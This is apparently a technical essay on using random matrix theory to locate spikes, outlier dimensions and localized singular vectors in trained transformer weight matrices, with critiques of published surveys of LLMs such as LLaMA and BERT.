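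Heavy tails probably don't explain these small eigenvalues. *Staircase phase transitions for the extreme eigenvalues of heavy-tailed sample correlation matrices* (2026) notes that, for covariance matrices of independent entries, finite variance is enough for the smallest eigenvalue to converge to the lower edge of the noise, but not for the largest to converge to the upper edge.

### Why extreme returns did not dominate the stock data

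Plerou and colleagues also ran a control with independent series that had the same distribution of returns as real stocks, and none of its eigenvectors were localized. This looks inconsistent with a calculation by Biroli and colleagues. For a matrix of this size with Student's t returns and μ = 3, they get a top eigenvalue of about 4.2, well above the edge at 1.94.

The likely reason is that Plerou and colleagues divided each series by its own standard deviation. An extreme return increases that standard deviation, so the division shrinks the return. More generally, correlations depend only on the direction of each series as a vector over time, not on its length. A series with one huge return points mostly towards one moment in time, but the other series point in random directions and are no more aligned with that direction than with any other. An isolated extreme return therefore produces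 no spike, although extreme returns in several stocks at the same moment can, as in a market crash.

*Almost sure convergence of the largest and smallest eigenvalues* (2020) simulates data with entries right at the boundary where the fourth moment becomes infinite. The top eigenvalue of the covariance matrix was 8.87, far outside the noise range, while that of the correlation matrix was 2.88, very close to the theoretical edge. The warning from Biroli and colleagues thus applies mainly to covariance matrices, and the industry vectors are unlikely to come from isolated extreme returns.

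### Clipping large entries

If large entries are the problem, one remedy is to clip them, replacing every entry larger in magnitude than some cutoff with the cutoff and keeping its sign. *Estimating Rank-One Spikes from Heavy-Tailed Noise via Self-Avoiding Walks* (Ding, Hopkins and Steurer, 2020) studies when this works for a symmetric matrix that contains a rank-one signal and independent noise with mean zero and variance 1.

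If all the noise entries have the same distribution, clipping works even for very heavy tails. After the entries are clipped and their average is subtracted, the top eigenvector is correlated with the signal whenever the signal's strength exceeds the usual detachment threshold by a fixed proportion. The clipping cutoff depends on that proportion, not on the matrix's size. The theorem requires every entry of the signal to be small, a condition similar to incoherence, because clipping would also damage a signal consisting of one large entry.

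Clipping can fail when the noise has different distributions at different positions. Ding and colleagues construct an example, which can be illustrated with a 10,000 by 10,000 matrix. Each noise entry is first about −20 with probability 0.25 percent and about 0.05 otherwise, so it has mean zero and variance 1. The sign is then reversed wherever the row number plus the column number is odd.

Clipping at 5 shrinks the rare large entries, so they no longer cancel the small ones. The average entry becomes about 0.037 at the even positions and −0.037 at the odd ones. This checkerboard is a rank-one pattern of strength 370, while a signal needs a strength of only about 100 to produce a spike in the original matrix. A signal of strength 150 would therefore rank below the checkerboard after clipping. The checkerboard's eigenvector is spread evenly across all positions, so the IPR would not show that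 clipping had created it.

A higher cutoff avoids this problem but leaves other kinds of noise untreated. Ding and colleagues show that no cutoff works for every noise distribution their model allows.

Computing the top eigenvector by repeated multiplication adds up products of entries along all paths through the matrix, including paths that use the same large entry many times. Their own method, which replaces the top eigenvector, counts only paths that never visit the same row or column index twice, so each entry appears at most once in a product. Its error depends only on the variance of the noise. It works down to the usual threshold with no assumption about the noise's tails beyond finite variance, provided the signal isn't concentrated on a few coordinates.

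In experiments on matrices with 100 to 1,000 rows, the method recovered the signal better than either the ordinary top eigenvector or clipping. A version that needs less computation, and only forbids immediate backtracking, often did as well, but Ding and colleagues have no proof that it always works.

### A signal behind sparse noise

In *Sparse corruption in low-rank matrix inference*, Adomaityte, Sicuro and Vivo (2025) asked when the top eigenvector recovers a spread-out signal if noise affects only a few entries in each row. They used the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that is not fully rigorous, and checked the results on simulated matrices.

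In their simplest case, the noise is the adjacency matrix of a random network in which every node has c links. The noise has a bulk that ends at 2√(c − 1), plus one eigenvalue at c that belongs to the constant vector. For a signal with mean zero and variance 1, the strength θ has two thresholds:

- above θ = (c − 2)/√(c − 1), the signal produces an eigenvalue outside the bulk;
- above θ = c(c − 2)/(c − 1), that eigenvalue is the largest.

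With c = 4, the thresholds are 1.15 and 2.67. Between them, only the second of the top two eigenvectors is correlated with the signal. At θ = 2, for example, its squared overlap with the signal is 0.41. At θ = 2.67 the two eigenvalues swap order, and the overlap of the top eigenvector jumps from 0 to 0.6.

As in the blog network, the structure of interest is in a later eigenvector because something else produces a larger eigenvalue. But here the IPR can't identify the unwanted eigenvector, because it is perfectly spread out. Subtracting the average entry from the matrix removes the unwanted eigenvalue, so the signal's eigenvalue is the largest as soon as it separates from the bulk.

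## Adapting the test to transformer weights with outlier dimensions

A hub in a network can localize an eigenvector even when no matrix entry in its row is large, and an outlier dimension in a transformer's weights can likewise localize singular vectors. But the rows and columns of a weight matrix represent different things, and the coordinates on one side are partly arbitrary. The left and right IPRs therefore need separate interpretations.

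### Which side faces the residual stream

Every projection matrix connects the residual stream to either the MLP neurons or the attention head coordinates inside a layer. Each head has its own attention pattern and, in LLaMA-2-7B, consists of 128 coordinates. The table gives the layout for that model.

| Matrix | Rows × columns | Left singular vector covers | Right singular vector covers |
|---|---|---|---|
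| Q, K, V | 4,096 × 4,096 | Heads | Residual stream |
| O | 4,096 × 4,096 | Residual stream | Heads |
| Gate, up | 11,008 × 4,096 | Neurons | Residual stream |
| Down | 4,096 × 11,008 | Residual stream | Neurons |

Some software stores the transposes of these weight matrices, which swaps the left and right singular vectors. You can detect this from the shape of the MLP matrices, but not from the shape of the square attention matrices.

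Localization on the residual side alone indicates an outlier dimension. Many neurons or head coordinates have unusually large weights from one residual coordinate in a reading matrix, or to it in a writing matrix. Localization on the neuron side alone indicates one neuron with large weights to or from many residual coordinates. Localization on both sides indicates a single weight that links one neuron to one residual coordinate. A super weight shows this pattern if it is large enough to produce a spike.

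In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) traced how both kinds of link work together in the second layer of LLaMA-2-7B. Outlier weights in the gate and up matrices make certain neurons respond extremely strongly to some tokens. Outlier weights in the down matrix then pass these responses to residual coordinates 1415 and 2533.

### Why an outlier dimension is usually a large row or column

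Many parts of a model use the same residual coordinate, so the weights for that coordinate can grow together. McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, call the rows that write to a coordinate its writer rows. To change the activation at one coordinate, they had to rescale its writer rows in every layer.

A whole row or column can also produce a spike with much smaller individual weights than a single entry can. In a query matrix, an outlier dimension is a column of 4,096 weights. By the earlier thresholds, an extra 1σ on each weight is enough to produce a spike, whereas a single entry would need 64σ. The column's norm is then 41 percent above the typical norm, while the threshold for a row of the down matrix is 27 percent.

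An outlier dimension can also be too weak to produce a spike. In a query matrix of pure noise, the column norms vary so little that a column would reach the four-standard-deviation cutoff of Dewage and colleagues with a norm only 4.4 percent above the mean. Norms in trained matrices vary more, which raises the cutoff. A coordinate could therefore count as persistent across many layers without producing a spike in any of them.

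### Folding the norm's gains into the weights

Most current language models apply RMSNorm before a layer reads the residual stream. This step divides the vector x by its root-mean-square value and then multiplies each coordinate x_j by a learned number g_j, called a gain. Multiplying the result by W is the same as multiplying the normalized vector by

W_folded = W diag(g),

where diag(g) is the matrix with the gains on its diagonal. Folding multiplies column j of W by g_j. Q, K and V share one set of gains, and the gate and up matrices share another. The writing matrices usually have no gains to fold.

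How strongly a layer responds to coordinate j depends on g_j as well as the stored matrix. If we double g_j and halve column j of Q, K and V, the model's output stays the same, but a spike that came from that column may disappear from the stored matrices. The folded matrices don't change, so they are the right choice for questions about what the layer computes. The stored matrices show which weights training made large.

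The test can give different results on the stored and folded matrices. In a transformer with 51 million parameters, McClendon and colleagues found gains of about 0.65 to 0.84 at the eight coordinates with the largest activations, compared with a median of about 1.25 for the rest. Suppose a query matrix with σ = 0.02 has one column with 1.7 times the typical norm. The stored matrix has a spike at 2.69, above the edge at 2.56. If that column's gain is 0.69 and the others are 1.25, the folded column has 0.94 times the typical norm, and the folded matrix has no spike. An unusually large gain can instead turn a column of ordinary weights into a localized spike.

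It is best to run the test on both the stored matrix and the version with the gains folded in. The gains cancel a residual-side spike that appears only in the stored matrix and create one that appears only in the folded matrix.

Scale vectors can replace an outlier dimension. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) adds a learned vector that multiplies the coordinates before RMSNorm instead of after it. Persistent high activations in single coordinates disappeared, and the peak activation fell from 1,960 to 988, because a few large values in the learned vector had the same effect as those activations. In such a model, testing only the weight matrices could miss the outlier. This vector also can't be folded exactly, because it changes the number that RMSNorm divides by.

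Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, convert such models to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the embedding and the writing matrices. Each writing matrix is multiplied by

M = I − 11ᵀ/d,

where d is the number of residual coordinates and 1 is the vector of all ones. Without this step, a writing matrix can have a spike whose left vector is constant. Such a spike adds the same amount to every residual coordinate, and every later LayerNorm removes it. After multiplication by M, the spike is gone.

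### Rotating the residual stream

Once the gains are in the weights, nothing in the model depends on the individual coordinates of the residual stream. Let R be any rotation of its d coordinates, that is, a matrix with RᵀR = I. Replace the stream x by Rx, every reading matrix W by WRᵀ and every writing matrix W by RW. A reading matrix then computes

(WRᵀ)(Rx) = Wx,

so every neuron and head receives the same input as before. Each layer adds R times its old output to the stream, which is what the rotated stream requires. RMSNorm still divides by the same number because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length. With matching changes to the embedding and the final output matrix, the model produces exactly the same outputs. *SliceGPT* proves this and uses it to compress models, by rotating the stream so that some coordinates carry little information and then deleting them.

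The effect on the singular vectors of a writing matrix is

RW = s₁(Ru₁)v₁ᵀ + s₂(Ru₂)v₂ᵀ + …

The vectors Ru₁, Ru₂ and so on still have length one and are perpendicular to each other, so this is the singular value decomposition of RW. The singular values and right vectors are unchanged, but R rotates each left vector. In a reading matrix, the right vectors rotate instead.

If R is a random rotation, Ru is a random direction for any u, and its average IPR is 3/(d + 2). But choosing R = Uᵀ, where the columns of U are the left singular vectors, puts each of those vectors on a single coordinate, with an IPR of 1. So the residual-side IPR of a given spike can have any value from 1/d to 1 in models that compute exactly the same function.

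The planted entry of 150σ in the 4,096 by 11,008 down matrix, where σ = 0.02, adds 3.0 at row i and column j. A random rotation spreads this entry across all 4,096 weights in column j, adding a typical size of 3.0/64 = 0.047, or 2.34σ, to each. The spike stays at 3.98 and the right IPR stays at 0.37, but the left IPR falls from 0.59 to 0.0007. The largest weight in the column is then only about 9σ. Deleting one entry no longer removes the spike, but a full shuffle now does.

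| Source in the down matrix | Residual IPR before | Residual IPR after | Neuron IPR, before and after | Apparent source after rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single large entry | 0.59 | 0.0007 | 0.37 | Large column (one neuron) |
| Large row (outlier dimension) | 0.59 | 0.0007 | 0.0003 | Spread-out pattern |
| Large column (one neuron) | 0.0007 | 0.0007 | 0.37 | Large column (one neuron) |

An outlier dimension thus leaves no sign of localization after rotation, while a single large weight can still be traced to its neuron.

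Rotated models are used in practice. *QuaRot* (Ashkboos, Mohtashami and colleagues, 2024) rotates language models before storing their numbers in 4 bits, since a few extreme values would otherwise waste most of the available range. It uses Hadamard matrices with random signs, whose entries, after scaling, are all plus or minus 1/√d. Such a matrix turns a single coordinate into a vector whose entries all have the same magnitude, with an IPR of 1/d instead of 3/d. Anyone testing a compressed model should first check whether its weights have already been rotated this way.

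Rotating a single matrix isn't a useful check, because the result on the residual side is known in advance. Inner products between residual-side vectors are more informative because rotation leaves them unchanged: (Ru)·(Rv) = u·v. If the left vector of a spike in one layer's down matrix nearly coincides with the right vectors of spikes in later query matrices, the layers share a direction in any coordinates. For two random directions, the squared inner product averages 1/4,096.

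### Neurons and attention heads

Neuron coordinates can't be rotated freely, because the MLP applies its nonlinear function f to each neuron separately, and f(Rh) generally differs from Rf(h). Reordering the neurons changes neither the model's output nor the IPR. *QuaRot* rotates neuron activations, but only by adding a rotation that the model must compute every time it runs.

The scale of a neuron is still partly arbitrary. In a gated MLP, we can multiply a neuron's row in the up matrix by 2 and halve its column in the down matrix without changing the output. A large column in the down matrix is therefore more convincing as an outlier if the matching row in the up matrix isn't correspondingly small. This rescaling doesn't change the product of the two norms.

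The value and output matrices can be rotated more freely. Within one head, only a weighted average over tokens comes between them, so rotating the head's 128 value coordinates and reversing the rotation in O doesn't change the model's output. *QuaRot* builds such rotations directly into the weights. These rotations can't mix heads, because each head averages over tokens with its own weights. A spike in V or O can therefore be meaningfully assigned to a head, but not to a coordinate within it. The squared mass in each block of 128 coordinates shows which head the spike belongs to. For a random vector, each of the 32 heads holds about 3 percent of the mass.

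Rotary position embeddings encode a token's position by turning pairs of query and key coordinates, each pair at its own rate. In models that use them, rotating queries and keys together preserves attention scores only if the rotation stays within these pairs, so we should add up the squared entries within each pair. In the third layer of LLaMA-2-7B, An and colleagues found that tokens with massive activations have aligned queries and keys at coordinates 58 and 122. These coordinates are 64 apart, so they form a single pair in the usual implementation.

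### Why trained models favour some residual coordinates

*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) reports 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280 in a typical layer of a model with 200 million parameters, even though the model's function doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The paper measured concentration by the kurtosis of the activation vector, which is the average fourth power of the coordinates divided by the square of their average square. If the coordinates have mean zero, this is n times the IPR, so a random direction again gives about 3, and the measured values were far higher.

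They first suspected that LayerNorm caused the outliers, but replacing it with a version that has a single gain for all coordinates didn't remove them. Rotating the trained model had almost no effect on its loss, which made limited numerical precision an unlikely explanation. They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers appeared in the layers' coordinates but not in the stream's. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers nearly vanished. Both models performed as well as the original, so the outliers are not necessary for good performance.

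This left the optimizer as the main suspected cause, although Elhage and colleagues called the conclusion provisional. Adam, the usual optimizer, divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient. In its first step, a gradient of (0.8, 0.6) moves both weights by the same amount. If we rotate the coordinates so that the gradient is (1, 0), only one weight moves. The two steps go in different directions, so training depends on the coordinates. Plain gradient descent (SGD) takes the same step in both cases.

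Later experiments support this explanation. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports kurtosis values of 140 for GPT-2 models trained with Adam, 70 with the related optimizer RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* describes the same contrast between Adam and SGD in a model with 12 million parameters. However, the GPT-2 model trained with SGD also learned most slowly and predicted text worst, so it might have had fewer outliers simply because it had learned less.

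*Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) shows that combining a redesigned transformer block with SOAP, an optimizer that doesn't rescale weights one by one in their original coordinates, largely avoids this problem without slowing training. Storing a 125-million-parameter model trained this way in 8 bits raised its perplexity only from 14.71 to 14.87. With Adam and the standard block, perplexity rose from 16.0 to 63.4.

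The largest of these tests is by Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, who trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without the usual outliers. They made three changes:

- They replaced Adam with Muon for all weights except the embeddings. Muon takes the gradient matrix UΣVᵀ, sets all its singular values to 1 and uses UVᵀ as the update. Rotating the gradient simply rotates this update.
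- They replaced the separate gains in RMSNorm with a single one.
- They added a learned matrix after the embedding and another before the final output, to spread out any outliers that Adam created in the embeddings.

Shorter runs on 100 billion tokens separated the effects. The table gives the excess kurtosis of the activations, which is the kurtosis minus 3.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
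|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon | 1,575 |
| Muon with embedding projection | 703 |
| Muon with single gain | 67 |
| Muon with both | 0.04 |

Changing only the optimizer did little to prevent outliers, and Elhage and colleagues had found the same when they changed only the norm. Any remaining step that treats coordinates separately seems to be enough to create outliers. The full method barely reduced quality, with an average benchmark score of 41.4 against 41.5 for Adam. Park and colleagues measured activations, not singular vectors, but residual-side localization should be much rarer in a model trained this way.

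Other training choices also affect whether outliers appear. *μnit Scaling* (2025) describes a way to scale a model's weights and activations so that it can train in 8-bit precision. It reports no outliers in the layer inputs of models with 1 to 13 billion parameters trained this way, whereas models of the same sizes with standard scaling consistently had them. The paper doesn't identify the cause of the difference.

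Which coordinates become outliers appears to depend largely on chance. McClendon and colleagues trained Pythia-410m three times, changing only the random seed, and found no overlap among the runs' three largest coordinates. Adam seems to keep the outliers large by rescaling their gradients. The researchers found that the raw gradients on the writer rows were about a hundred times too weak to offset weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights, but the rescaled gradients were strong enough. Why some large coordinates survive and others fade remains unexplained.

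### Splitting fused and multi-head matrices

Some models stack Q, K and V into one matrix, or the gate and up matrices into one. These should be separated before the test because their scales can differ. Suppose Q, K and V are pure noise, two with σ = 0.02 and the third with σ = 0.04. The stacked matrix has singular values up to about 5.5, but the edge formula with the average variance gives 4.9. The singular values above 4.9 would look like spikes, with left vectors concentrated on the σ = 0.04 block.

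Splitting Q further into heads makes large single entries easier to find. In one head's 128 by 4,096 matrix, an entry needs to be only 27σ to produce a spike, compared with 64σ in the full matrix. But an outlier dimension that all heads share becomes harder to find. Each head contains only 128 of the column's weights, so each weight would need an extra 2.4σ to produce a spike, compared with 1σ in the full matrix. It makes sense to test both the full matrix and the separate heads.

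### Row and column norms as a control

In a writing matrix, shuffling the entries within each row shows whether the norm of an outlier dimension is enough to explain a spike. In a reading matrix, outlier dimensions are columns, so we shuffle within each column instead.

You can't distinguish an outlier dimension from a super weight by row norm alone. In the down matrix, a row has 1.74 times the typical norm if it contains a single entry of 150σ or if each of its weights has an extra 1.43σ. The single entry accounts for 67 percent of its row's squared norm, while no weight in the other row accounts for more than a fraction of a percent.

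Outlier dimensions can also hide other spikes. If a tenth of the rows in the down matrix have twice the typical norm, the upper edge of the noise rises from 3.38 to about 5.2. A spread-out pattern of strength 3.0 would normally produce a spike at 3.98, but now it produces none. If we divide the large rows by 2 and decompose the matrix again, the edge returns to 3.38 and the pattern appears as a spike at 3.90. If only a few rows were large, the pattern would still produce a spike without rescaling, but further down the list.

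The rescaling should divide each row or column by its median absolute weight, which one extreme entry barely changes, instead of by its norm. Dividing by the norm would shrink the 150σ entry to 86σ, so close to the 82σ threshold that its spike would be hard to distinguish from the noise. Rescaling is only a way to look for hidden patterns. In a reading matrix it is equivalent to changing the gains, so the rescaled matrix no longer describes what the layer computes.

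### Massive activations without spikes

A massive activation need not leave a spike in any one weight matrix, partly because an activation depends on the input as well as the weight. For example, a neuron with an activation of 1,000 and a weight of 1.0 to a residual coordinate adds 1,000 to that coordinate. With σ = 0.02, that weight is only 50σ, well below the threshold for a spike.

Massive activations can also build up from many small contributions. If 20 layers each add 100 at the same coordinate, the total is 2,000, although the weights in each layer may be unremarkable. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury et al., 2025) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly in LLaMA-2-7B but grow in several steps across the middle layers of Falcon-2-11B, and it finds none in OLMo-2-7B. Conjecture's *Basic facts about language models during training* (2023)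 describes weight outliers in the Pythia models that are far milder than the outliers in their activations.

*S2D* (Chavan, Lele et al., 2026) directly measured the link between spikes and activations in three image encoders. For the largest activation in a feed-forward layer, it split the output into contributions s_r u_r(v_r·x) from each singular component r and calculated the share that came from the top three components, using absolute values. The share was 95 percent or more in two of the three SigLIP2 layers and 89 percent in one layer of the older SigLIP. In the other six cases, including all three CLIP layers, it was below 20 percent. The paper concludes that dominant singular values cause activation outliers, but its measurements support this only for some layers. The same calculation can show whether a particular spike contributes to a particular massive activation.

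## What surveys of trained models have found

Several groups have compared individual weight matrices from trained networks with random matrix theory. None tried to trace individual spikes to single weights, but most examined the singular vectors in some way, and their results narrow down where the spikes could come from.

### Image classifiers

Thamm and colleagues trained three kinds of small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They also downloaded three larger networks (AlexNet, VGG16 and VGG19) trained on the much bigger ImageNet collection.

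They first looked at the gaps between neighbouring singular values. In a random matrix, neighbouring values repel each other, so very small gaps are rare. The gaps in every trained matrix they tested matched this prediction. Most of each spectrum therefore still behaves like noise after training, although this check isn't sensitive to a handful of spikes.

One survey tested the singular vectors with the IPR and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. The test gives each vector a p-value, the probability that a random vector would deviate from the Gaussian at least as much, which averages 0.5 for random vectors. In the fully connected layers of a small network, AlexNet, and VGG19, the vectors with small and intermediate singular values looked random. Only those with the largest singular values had clearly lower p-values and higher IPRs. In one convolutional layer, the vectors with small singular values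 also deviated, but this result is less certain because the layer had only 300 singular values.

Thamm and colleagues then varied how much training changed the weights by multiplying the network's final outputs by a number α before turning them into probabilities. When α is large, tiny changes in the weights are enough to fit the data, which researchers call lazy learning. Fitting the data with a small α requires large changes, which they call rich learning.

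| Regime | α | Test accuracy | Singular values whose vectors deviate from random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lazy | 5 | 50.4% | None |
| Typical | 1 | 55.2% | Largest |
| Rich | 0.5 | 52.7% | Largest and smallest |

The vector test did not detect useful information that training had stored in the lazy network's second hidden layer. When Thamm and colleagues restored that layer's initial weights, accuracy fell from 50.4 to 42.3 percent. The information became visible when they subtracted the initial weights from the final ones and found that the vectors with the largest singular values of the difference were not random.

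Subtracting the initial weights from the trained weights is useful when the initial weights are available, because it can reveal weaker patterns. The detachment threshold is proportional to the noise level, so if the difference has a tenth of the full matrix's noise, patterns ten times weaker can produce spikes. However, the developers of most large language models don't publish the initial weights.

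Martin and Mahoney had described the large singular values of many trained networks as following a power law, as in some heavy-tailed random matrices. Thamm and colleagues rejected a power law in six of the eight layers they tested, and doubted that trained weight matrices are heavy-tailed in this sense. The matrices could still contain a few extreme weights, because one very large entry can produce a single spike without giving the rest of the spectrum a power-law tail.

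The raised IPRs can't settle where the spikes came from either, because of the averaging and the one-sided analysis described earlier.

### Both ends of the spectrum in language models

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Locating Information in Large Language Models via Random Matrix Theory*, applied the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to right singular vectors from two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and BERT, an older Google model with 768 residual coordinates. They again averaged the p-values over 15 neighbours and did not compute IPRs.

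In BERT's query and attention output matrices, the vectors with the largest singular values deviated most from random vectors. In the first matrix of BERT's MLP, the strongest deviations were among the vectors with the smallest singular values. An attention output matrix from Llama-3.1-8B had deviations at both ends of the singular value range.

The low end of the spectrum matters because the noise bulk of a non-square matrix also has a lower edge, at σ|√n − √m|. BERT's first MLP matrix is 3,072 by 768, so its noise bulk runs from about 28σ to 83σ. In the first layer, the trained matrix had singular values beyond both edges. A singular value below the lower edge belongs to an input direction that the layer largely ignores, which a network can learn to do.

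Staats and colleagues tested whether the unusual vectors were related to the data. They ran BERT on texts from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, and recorded the activations x entering each layer. The eigenvectors of the average of xxᵀ are the main directions in which these activations vary or are large. For each right singular vector, they found the eigenvector that had the largest inner product with it.

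In the first layer's MLP matrix, the singular vectors with the largest and smallest singular values had best overlaps above 0.5 with the activations, compared with about 0.11 expected by chance for the best of 768 directions. Vectors inside the noise bulk overlapped much less. Averaged over all layers, the spikes of the query and key matrices also overlapped strongly with the activations, while those of the value and output matrices overlapped little.

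This is good evidence that many of these directions reflect something in the data, but it doesn't show that the vectors are spread out. If one residual coordinate has much larger activations than the rest, one of the main activation directions lies almost entirely on that coordinate. If the weight matrix also has a large column there, the resulting spike has a right singular vector on the same coordinate, and the two directions match almost perfectly. So an outlier dimension would pass this check as easily as a pattern shared by hundreds of coordinates.

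Outlier dimensions can explain only a few of the matches, though. The right singular vectors are perpendicular to each other, so at most three of them can have an overlap above 0.5 with any one direction.

An outlier dimension can also produce a localized singular vector at the low end of the spectrum. If training shrinks one column of a reading matrix to zero, the matrix has a singular value of zero whose right singular vector lies entirely on that column's coordinate. This could happen at a coordinate with large activations that the layer has learned to ignore. A search that covers only the spikes would miss this vector.

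To test whether the unusual directions mattered, Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ to 73.6 percent accuracy. They then set a tenth of the singular values to zero at a time, in all matrices of one type. Removing the largest tenth always reduced accuracy the most. In the first MLP matrices, removing the smallest tenth also caused a large drop, which agrees with the vector test. The smallest singular values of the key matrices also had unusual vectors, but removing them had no significant effect on BoolQ. Removing them did affect a different task, so a learned direction can be irrelevant to a particular benchmark.

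A later version of the work, *Small Singular Values Matter* (2025), reports that removing the singular values that deviate from random matrix theory raises perplexity far more than removing values from the bulk. After fine-tuning, the smallest tenth of the singular values can be the third most influential part of the spectrum.

A drop in performance after removing spectral directions doesn't prove that the network learned those directions. Staats and colleagues point out that when a matrix stays random throughout training, later layers can adapt to its details. Removing part of its spectrum then hurts performance, even though the matrix contains nothing learned.

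### Spike counts in eleven transformers

Dewage and colleagues conducted the broadest of these surveys, analyzing the attention matrices of 11 transformers with up to 8 billion parameters. They report many outlying singular values in query matrices and far fewer in some value matrices. They did not examine singular vectors, so the survey can't show which spikes are localized.

The survey's estimate of the noise level is too low, so its counts need a correction. Assuming the standard edge formula, the Marchenko-Pastur law predicts what the same counting rule would give for pure noise. In the table, "share" means the outliers' share of the matrix's total squared singular values.

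| Matrix | Shape | Reported outliers per layer | Outliers in pure noise | Reported share | Share in pure noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,519 | 1,290 | 88% | 72% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, value | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,392 | 1,290 | 79% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 1,535 | 1,290 | 90% | 72% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 341 | 140 | 75% | 25% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 219 | 140 | 43% | 25% |
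| Qwen2.5-0.5B, value | 128 × 896 | 13 | 11 | 16% | 15% |

Most of the reported outliers in the square matrices would also appear in pure noise. The value matrices of Qwen2.5-0.5B are almost indistinguishable from noise by this measure. The key matrices of LLaMA-3-8B differ from noise the most, with over twice the expected count and three times the expected share.

The correction undermines one of the survey's main findings. LLaMA-3-8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values, so its key and value matrices have 1,024 rows. Dewage and colleagues found about one-sixth as many outliers in the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B as in those of LLaMA-2-7B, and suggested that shared heads store information differently. But under the same counting rule, the change in shape alone would cut the count for pure noise to about one-ninth. Relative to noise,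 the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B have more outliers than those of LLaMA-2-7B.

The two surveys of language models also report different outlier counts for attention output matrices. Dewage and colleagues count an average of 1,490 outliers per output matrix in LLaMA-3-8B, while Staats and colleagues describe only a few in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. Staats and colleagues used the noise level expected at the start of training instead of estimating it from each matrix. This can instead undercount outliers, because they found that regularization, which shrinks weights during training, had strongly affected Llama's output matrices. If the noise has shrunk too, the fixed edge is too high and hides weaker spikes. The true number probably lies between the two counts.

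### What the removal experiments compared

When Dewage and colleagues removed all 112,458 supposed outliers from Mistral-7B, its scores on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA fell to about the level of guessing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the score fell from 0.627 to 0.269 (guessing gives 0.25). On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two choices per question, it fell from 0.823 to 0.508.

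As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen singular values from below the threshold. In LLaMA-2-7B, this lowered the HellaSwag score only from 0.760 to 0.710, though the MMLU score fell from 0.458 to 0.329. They did not run this control on Mistral-7B, so the comparison is between different models.

The two removals also differ in size. In a query matrix of LLaMA-2-7B, the singular values above the threshold hold 88 percent of the total squared singular values, while an equal number chosen at random from below it hold about 7 percent. Removing the first group therefore takes away about 12 times as much of the matrix. Even in a pure noise matrix, removing the largest values would take away more than removing the same number of smaller ones. A fairer control would remove the same share of the total squared singular values from each part of the spectrum.

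Value matrices can evidently hold essential information in singular values below the threshold, which contradicts the idea that these values are mostly noise. Removing 7,013 of them from the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, about a fifth of all the singular values in those matrices, lowered the model's MMLU score from 0.660 to 0.254. Removing almost seven times as many from the output matrices lowered it only to 0.606.

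### Coordinates that stand out in many layers

The survey's evidence for outlier dimensions is stronger because it comes from comparing row and column norms directly and doesn't depend on the noise estimate. The table gives the number of persistent dimensions (those that stand out in at least three layers) for each type of attention matrix.

| Model | Any of the four | Key | Query | Output | Value |
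|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 11 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| LLaMA-1-7B | 52 | 51 | 21 | 15 | 2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 54 | 52 | 33 | 17 | 1 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 164 | 98 | 87 | 43 | 44 |

Some coordinates stand out in almost every layer. In LLaMA-2-7B, coordinate 1512 has an unusually large row in all 32 output matrices, but an unusually large column in only three query matrices and two key matrices. Attention layers apparently write to it strongly but seldom read from it with large weights. Coordinate 2533, which carries massive activations, has the opposite emphasis, standing out in all 32 query matrices but only 13 output matrices. It also stands out in 12 key matrices and one value matrix.

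Chance can't explain this, because if norms varied like independent Gaussian draws, the probability that any of 4,096 coordinates would stand out in three or more of 32 query matrices would be less than one in a million.

Small RMSNorm gains are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. A large column can compensate for a small gain at the same coordinate, but the query, key and value matrices share the same gains, and LLaMA-2-7B has 52 persistent dimensions in its key matrices and only one in its value matrices. The key matrices therefore give these coordinates more weight than the value matrices do, whatever the gains are.

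These large rows and columns may not produce spikes, since a norm can pass the survey's cutoff and still be far too small to produce one. Dewage and colleagues report how often a coordinate passes the cutoff, but not by how much.

Their description of the output matrices also appears to contain a mistake. They report that unusually large weights form bands along the rows of query matrices and the columns of output matrices, and they interpret the bands in output matrices as preferred residual coordinates. But by their own definition, the rows of an output matrix correspond to residual coordinates and its columns to head coordinates, so either the bands run along the rows or they show preferred heads. This doesn't affect the counts of persistent dimensions, which are based on the row norms of the output matrices.

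### Large individual weights

Dewage and colleagues also looked for large individual weights, defined as those more than four standard deviations from zero. They then set these weights to zero in LLaMA-3-8B, one type of matrix at a time. The last column of the table gives the number of large weights that a Gaussian distribution would produce.

| Matrices | Weights above 4σ | Share of all weights | MMLU after removal (0.660 before) | Expected if Gaussian |
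|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 883,337 | 0.16% | 0.488 | 34,000 |
| Key | 234,239 | 0.17% | 0.442 | 8,500 |
| Value | 98,866 | 0.07% | 0.612 | 8,500 |

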